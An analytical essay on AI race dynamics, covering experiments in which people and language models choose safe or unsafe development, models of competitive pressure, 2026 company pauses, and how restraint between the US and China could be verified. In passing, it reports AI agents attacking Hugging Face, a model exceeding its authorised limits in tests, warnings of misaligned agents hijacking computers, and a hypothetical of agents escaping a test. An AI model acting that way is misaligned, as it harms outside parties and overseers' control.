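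Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved a player 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

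Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival got 2.4 points, and the rival got 0.6. Each player got 2 if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe.

Players who chose Unsafe development risked a setback at the end of the race that would wipe out everything they had earned in it, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

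Suppose each player had to choose one policy and keep to it for nine rounds, the average length of a race. A player's expected points would be:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

This is a deadlock at 10% and a stag hunt at 60% and 90%. But players could change their choice every round, and a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. In the 60% group, that move would carry a risk of less than 7% and raise the player's expected points from 59 to about 103. All three groups therefore had a strong incentive to play Unsafe occasionally.

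From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing early results, took significantly more risks than the other two. People therefore paid some attention to the danger, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90%.

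Players paid more attention to their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival chose Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after a rival chose Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If a player who was level chose Unsafe 50% of the time, a player one step behind would choose it about 57% of the time and a player one step ahead about 43%. This result is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant when each player's first move is left out. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to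 choose it again. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and of the rival's moves only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need repeating. A more basic problem is that no participants developed the technology alone, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful. It does suggest that people already in a race copy each other's risk-taking.

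The experiment is also weak evidence about governments. The participants could lose only a few pounds, they couldn't negotiate, and their setbacks hurt nobody else. A government has far more to lose, which should make it more careful, but other countries would bear part of the harm from its mistakes, which should encourage it to take more risk.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that the models differed from one another far more than the averages for people in different risk groups did. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models, compared with 56% for people.

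These averages can mislead. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people showed no such switch.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. In some of these races, the instructions described the company's executive as cautious or as fond of risk. The models chose Unsafe at these rates:

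| Model and instructions | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano, no description** | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| **GPT-5-nano, fond of risk** | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano, no description** | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

Without a description of an executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but when the executive was described as fond of risk, it took more when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, like the pattern among people, arises because a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be leading. The description mattered much more than position. Across the models they tested this way, describing the executive as most fond of risk rather than most cautious raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

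It isn't clear that the seven models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The seven may have done better. The results also don't show how officials would behave. The results would be more directly relevant if a government or company let AI agents make such choices, because the wording of the agents' instructions might then affect safety more than the state of the race does.

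### How much of the pressure comes from competition

A company may hurry for reasons unrelated to its rivals, and the experiments can't separate those reasons from competition. Gan tries to separate them with his model of three AI companies. He asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small.

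If one rule set the pace for all three companies, the only cost of delay would be getting their money later. Gan puts this discounting cost at 0.25% a month, so the companies would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by at least 0.25%.

A company that sets its own pace has more to lose by waiting. A month's delay also lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize, which Gan's numbers make worth another 2.5%. The total cost of waiting is therefore 2.75%. But a catastrophe would ruin all three companies, so each one bears only a third of the harm that its own research may cause. The hazard must fall by three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, before the company will wait. Gan writes this hurdle as

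N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle divides as follows:

| Source of pressure | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay |
|---|---|
| **Discounting** | 0.25% |
| **Shared hazard** | 0.50% |
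| **Contest for the prize** | 7.50% |

The contest looks overwhelming here, but that is partly because the shared hazard multiplies it. To see how much each contributes, Gan removes them one at a time. The results depend on how dangerous development at full speed is:

| | Full speed carries a 75% risk | Full speed carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies race** | 75% | 25% |
| **No contest for the prize** | 12% | about 10% |
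| **Each company bears all the harm from its research** | 33% | about 8% |
| **One rule for all companies** | 6% | 4% |

In the first column, removing the contest closes about 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. But if each company already bears all the harm, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65% in the first column and 44% in the second.

Gan sets the strength of the contest to match an assumed pace, so that strength would also include the effect of anything else that makes companies hurry, such as investor pressure or a belief that AI is safe.

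Company leaders who believe the risk from AI is low might hurry even if nobody were chasing them. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, Gan can't fit a contest to the assumed pace, because discounting and the shared hazard are enough to make companies race at least that fast. The median AI researcher's estimate in surveys is below 12%, though the surveys don't cover a rapid takeoff, which would probably be more dangerous.

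### What companies did in 2026

A change in Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest sign that rivals affect a company's precautions. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It no longer promised to pause when it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This makes caution depend on the state of the race, as the theory predicts. But a weaker promise doesn't prove that the company became less careful, and it paused some of its work later that year.

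Competition doesn't always override caution at the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI had already paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

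Still, the pauses were short. In Gan's model, a two-week delay lowers a company's odds of beating a given rival by about 4%, while a one-year delay lowers them by about 60%. Both companies also paused at around the same time, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead, and they paused after their models had misbehaved. The pauses show that companies will accept a small competitive loss to deal with a visible problem. They are much weaker evidence that a company would delay for a year to prevent a disaster when there had been no warning signs.

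Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for something more demanding than a pause after an accident. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to what employees have, so they could check training as well as finished models and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with other countries.

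Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned AI agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise. Alberto reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

This fits the view that competition prevents caution at least as well as the view that it doesn't, because a company that could safely slow down alone wouldn't need its rivals to agree. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the dangers worse. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows almost to a halt, the other two cut the share of compute they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement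 that a common rule would bring.

The companies' motives are also open to question. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay, and some readers took it as marketing. A leading company might also benefit from limits that kept its rivals from catching up. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence than the essay, because it lets outsiders catch the company if it breaks its word.

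In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. If he is right, pressure on developers to hurry matters a great deal, because it could make them less careful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that careful work can prevent most problems with today's systems but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence.

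### Safety as a competitive advantage

Competition might also make developers safer, because customers don't want products that fail and armies don't want weapons that hit their own side. Anthropic has long based its strategy on this idea, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies usually become much more interested in it. He says customers sometimes have the same effect.

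This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, though Amodei is describing his own company's success. thezvi worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing itself, when it could set the same example from second place. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

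Customers reward only the kinds of safety that matter to them. Suppose a safety test would delay a model by two weeks and cost its developer $30 million in sales. If the test prevented failures that would cost the developer $50 million in business, the developer would run it. If those failures would cost the developer only $10 million but do $200 million of harm to strangers, the developer would skip the test, although it would be worth far more than it cost.

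A close rival makes both delay and failure more damaging to a developer. Customers can buy another model while they wait for a delayed release, and they can switch if a released model fails. Competition should therefore help most with frequent, visible failures and least with rare disasters that mainly hurt people other than the customers.

GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between. A model that exceeds its authorised limits endangers outsiders, but it is also a poor assistant, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Armies have similar reasons to want reliable AI, but they can't fully test a weapon for a major war until there is one. A government that expects to lose might also prefer an unreliable weapon to none. The human experiment also gives some reason to doubt that self-interest is enough to prevent risk-taking, since players chose Unsafe more often than not even though the setback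 hurt only the player who took the risk.

### From rival states to rival companies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns rivalry between companies. In Gan's model, companies compete for a commercial prize at home and have no foreign rivals. Rivalry between the United States and China can make American models more dangerous only if it affects what the companies that build them do.

Rivalry between states could make developers take more risk by discouraging regulation. When Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, he said that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The accord that six companies signed at the White House two weeks later is voluntary and sets no penalties. If fear of China stops Washington from imposing one rule on all the companies, then rivalry between states is responsible for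 most of the danger in Gan's example, even if the companies never think about China. But Trump might oppose regulation anyway and cite China only because it is a convenient argument.

Government purchases could increase the pressure more directly. If the Pentagon gave its largest contracts to the company with the most capable AI system, coming first would be more valuable. In Gan's model, tripling the prize raises the share of compute that companies put into research from 50% to 95%, the most the model allows, and raises the risk from 75% to 81%. Cutting the prize to a third lowers the research share to 8% and the risk to 49%. If a government divided its contracts among all the companies that passed a demanding safety test, it would reduce the reward for coming first and give companies a reason to be careful.

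Rivalry also encourages secrecy. A government that feared Chinese spies might classify the most advanced AI work, and outside evaluators might then be unable to report what went wrong. Other developers learned from the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI and independent investigators published accounts of it. Without such accounts, teams in a secret programme might each repeat the same mistake.

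Secrecy would also rule out one of Gan's remedies, which is for every company to publish its findings on how to make AI more capable as soon as it has them. In his model, no company could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Real companies would probably withhold some findings. Even if they didn't, China could read the findings too, so a government determined to stay ahead would have good reason to forbid publication.

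Rivalry between states could sometimes make domestic competition less dangerous. A government that wanted to beat China might merge its leading companies to pool their chips and researchers. In Gan's model, going from three companies to two cuts the share of compute used for research from 50% to 11% and the risk from 75% to 53%. That benefit would shrink if the government then pushed the merged companies to move faster, or if China responded with a larger project.

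## Whether restraint between rivals can be verified and kept

Secrecy also makes a race harder to stop. A government that hides its AI work from spies hides it from inspectors too, so it can't show a rival that it has slowed down. Even if the United States and China both prefer restraint, an agreement can last only if each can catch the other cheating in time to respond and inspections don't expose secrets that either side values more than the agreement.

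### How soon cheating must come to light

Suppose the two countries choose every year whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races while the other holds back gets 5. Each country holds back until the other races, and then races for good.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of getting 1 next year. It is lower for an impatient government, and also for one that thinks the contest may be over by then. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year, so restraint holds when

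3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

If the rival takes n years to notice and respond, the cheating country collects 5 for n years instead of one. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δⁿ, so δⁿ must be at least 1/2:

| Years before the rival responds | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.71 |
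| **3** | 0.79 |
| **5** | 0.87 |
| **10** | 0.93 |

A patient government that sees a 20% chance each year that the contest will end has a discount factor of 0.8. It would keep the agreement if its rival needed three years to respond to cheating, but not if its rival needed four.

Real inspectors can't guarantee that they will find a violation by a certain date. If they find it with probability q each year, restraint holds when the discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + q). A 50% chance of detection each year requires a discount factor of at least 0.67, and a 10% chance requires at least 0.91. Imperfect inspections can work if both governments care enough about later years.

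All this assumes that a cheating country can't use its extra years to win outright and so escape the punishment.

### What inspectors would look for

Counting chips would not be enough to verify a halt in AI progress, because better algorithms and data let a developer do more with the chips it has. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore asks how governments could check research as well. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. The paper lists 28 measures, from whistleblower rewards to software that reads a company's code. Each kind of inspection misses something and gives something away:

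| What inspectors check | Cheating they could detect | Cheating they could miss | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Forbidden new designs, chips missing from declared stocks | Chips hidden before the agreement | How much compute the country has |
| **Data centres** | Large undeclared sites, suspicious patterns of power use | Small clusters, training disguised as ordinary use | Where important computers are and what they can do |
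| **Training runs** | Forbidden methods or data | Runs on undeclared chips | Code, algorithms and training data |
| **Research** | Forbidden experiments at known companies | Secret teams, small experiments | Plans and unpublished ideas |

Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody knows how to find every cluster of that size.

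Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a large data centre. If inspectors reviewed the training code at every declared data centre, they could catch the team when it tried to use an undisclosed method. These reviews would not stop a government with its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

Secret projects also need staff, and Scher estimates that only some tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier AI development. Intelligence agencies could therefore watch many of them, and any of them could report a violation. Scher suggests rewarding informants along the lines of an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who reported a classified military project would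 risk prison, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

Once AI can do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any people, so few insiders could report it. This is a good reason to negotiate early. But Scher sees one advantage in automation, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

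Inspectors could have offices at companies that openly work on AI, as American nuclear regulators have had at power plants since 1978. AI software could also read the companies' code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. That would protect secrets, but each country would have to trust that the software was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Testing finished models for unexplained improvements would reveal less about how a company works, but it would miss any model a government hides.

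The precedents for verifying restraint are mixed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. A right to inspect may still deter cheating, but governments may be reluctant to use it against a powerful country.

Scher guesses that outlawing the research would by itself cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. That may be true of companies and universities, but a law does little to restrain the government that enforces it. Scher also warns that governments could use enforcement powers for political repression. Employee monitoring and searches carry much more of this risk than rewards for whistleblowers.

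### Why inspection may cost too much

Even if inspections worked, a government might refuse them because of what inspectors would see. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain this by asking how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

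Nuclear technology is comparatively easy to inspect. It is housed in separate facilities, so an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visits a power plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. States could accept intrusive inspections because they risked exposing mostly nuclear secrets.

Limits on AI are hard to verify without exposing secrets. Software that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also coordinate a swarm of drones, so an inspector would have to look inside it to know what it was for. Because armed forces and companies use AI for so many purposes, the inspector might also discover weaknesses in weapons or learn trade secrets. Any inspection thorough enough to verify an agreement would therefore threaten the inspected country's security. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, and conclude that an AI equivalent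 of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for the most general models.

Their argument is more convincing against limits on military AI than against a limit on all large training runs. Under a general limit, inspectors would need to know how large a run was, but not whether its purpose was military or civilian. They would still need access to military data centres, because otherwise each country would suspect the other of hiding forbidden runs there. A general limit would therefore reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets, but not remove it.

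Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable by giving it separate hardware, watermarks or special safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The agreement would keep arms control possible later without limiting anything now.

Under this plan, a mark can prove that a system is military, but an unmarked system could be military too, because an army that wanted to surprise its enemy would leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that neither the United States nor China will get far ahead. A country that expected a decisive lead would have much less reason to join.

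### How growth in compute weakens a pause

A pause can become less stable even if both countries obey it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends his earlier work on competing companies to two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep installing chips, doubling their compute every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a country that cheats later has more compute to cheat with.

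If the follower starts a secret project on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice its original lag. It takes this long because the follower used to get 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months.

Gan combines this with a simple game in which a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. If inspectors discover the advance before the follower catches up, the leader resumes development and both countries get 1.

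Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught, c, is high enough that

c × 1 + (1 − c) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that c must be at least 32%. If inspectors find violations at an average rate of m a month, the chance that they find one within w months is 1 − exp(−m × w). To reach 32%, m has to be 0.383/w, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring required.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in Gan's example. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it. The agreement can therefore work only when

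27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5,

or when w is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9 the pause is worth less than a race, which is worth 1, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between their models hasn't changed.

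Gan finds that, in general, a pause can work only as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the longest workable pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to resume development after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research, it rises to 25.5 months, because the pause then becomes safer and more valuable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a five-year pause, about three times the limit in the main example.

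Inspectors have even less time when countries are closely matched. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so no agreement works unless monitoring becomes cheaper. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint begins only after the leader has let its rival catch up. Chip controls could make a pause easier to verify by slowing the follower and giving inspectors more time, but they might also make China less willing to agree to one.

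The 18.9 months depend on payoffs and a cost of monitoring that Gan chose, so they are not a forecast. The mechanism is more believable than the number, and it suggests that an agreement should limit the stock of chips as well as their use. In the model, the time the follower needs would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. In practice, secretly developed better algorithms could still shorten it, so governments would also need some of Scher's checks on research.

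Gan's assumption that the moment when the follower overtakes the leader is decisive matters as much as his numbers. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, for example in a cyberattack.

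A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

The cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the exposed secrets that worry Vaynman and Volpe. On the first day, the pause is worth 0.64 more than a race after subtracting that cost. A country would therefore refuse to join if inspections damaged its security by more than 0.64.

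In Gan's model, an agreement not to race can be harder to enforce when racing is more dangerous. His payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but his simulation of a race gives 80%. With the simulated risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than resume a race that would probably end in disaster. Its threat to resume is then not believable, so monitoring can't deter cheating. Safety research eventually makes racing less dangerous and the threat believable, but the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. An agreement to avoid a very dangerous race therefore needs some punishment other than racing, such as sanctions or, more dangerously, sabotage.

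### How an agreement ends

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps the compute a developer may use to train a model. Finke assumes that no country could switch off another's chips, so each government would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Concern for reputation is a weak restraint on a government that expects to win a decisive advantage by cheating.

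Earlier treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment offer little guidance on when to lift limits on AI. None of those Finke examined sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave. An AI treaty needs such conditions because its members would give up economic benefits for as long as the limits lasted.

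Finke wants the conditions for raising the cap to track the actual risk, be easy to check, leave governments some freedom and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed date is easy to check, but AI may not be safe by then. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but a government might resent having to obey a verdict it disagreed with.

Restraint also weakens as a fixed end date approaches. In the repeated game, a country that cheats in the last year gains 2 but loses any chance of renewal. With a discount factor of 0.8, permanent renewal is worth 8 more to the country than a race, so it will comply only if it thinks the chance of renewal is at least 25%. Companies that expect the cap to end could spend the last months preparing to race ahead when it does.

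Finke recommends that the treaty run for a fixed first period, with a new organisation set up at the start to work out the conditions for resuming development safely. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice, which is less than most treaties require. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, so members would have time to react if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

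The right to withdraw could make cheating less common, because a worried government could leave legally and its rival could resume development at the same time. But governments may disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations still doesn't recognise its departure.

### What the United States and China have agreed

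American and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026, and their agreements on AI are mostly about communication. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries will also have a channel for discussing AI incidents, but that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

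CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred wording, but to limit superintelligence, negotiators would have to agree on what it is.

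The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, and the channel gives neither country a way to check the other's claims. The channel also doesn't limit chips, training or research. Trump said at the time of the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

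The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November came closer to restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he puts it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would allow AI to choose targets by itself once a person had started the operation.

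China's account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is consistent with what Bessent said, but as reported, Xi was urging both countries to act, and he didn't single out military decisions. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the meeting. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent didn't make clear whether the leaders had agreed on any written mechanism for carrying out the promise.

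An earlier promise is better documented. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports that in November 2024 the White House said the American and Chinese leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese government's summary included the same point. The promise Bessent describes is much broader, but the evidence for it is mainly his word.

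A promise to keep a person involved in military decisions made with AI would be very hard to verify. A person who studies an AI system's plan for an hour and a person who approves it in two seconds are both "involved", and neither leaves evidence a satellite could photograph. Inspectors would need access to command systems, which are among the last things a country would show a rival. Each government still has some reason to keep the promise, since neither wants a faulty program to start a war. A promise that serves both sides needs little verification, unlike a limit on training, which each side might gain by breaking.

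Neither country presented the agreement as a reason to slow down. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition and that American companies had to keep their lead. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he could have meant separate domestic rules as easily as a joint limit.

The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit, which opens near Miami on 14 December 2026. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi will attend. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026) lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies, so limits on AI don't appear to be a priority. A modest first step would be for the two countries to agree on which incidents they must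 report. If they also exchanged lists of their largest data centres, each could check the other's list with its own satellites before letting any inspectors in.
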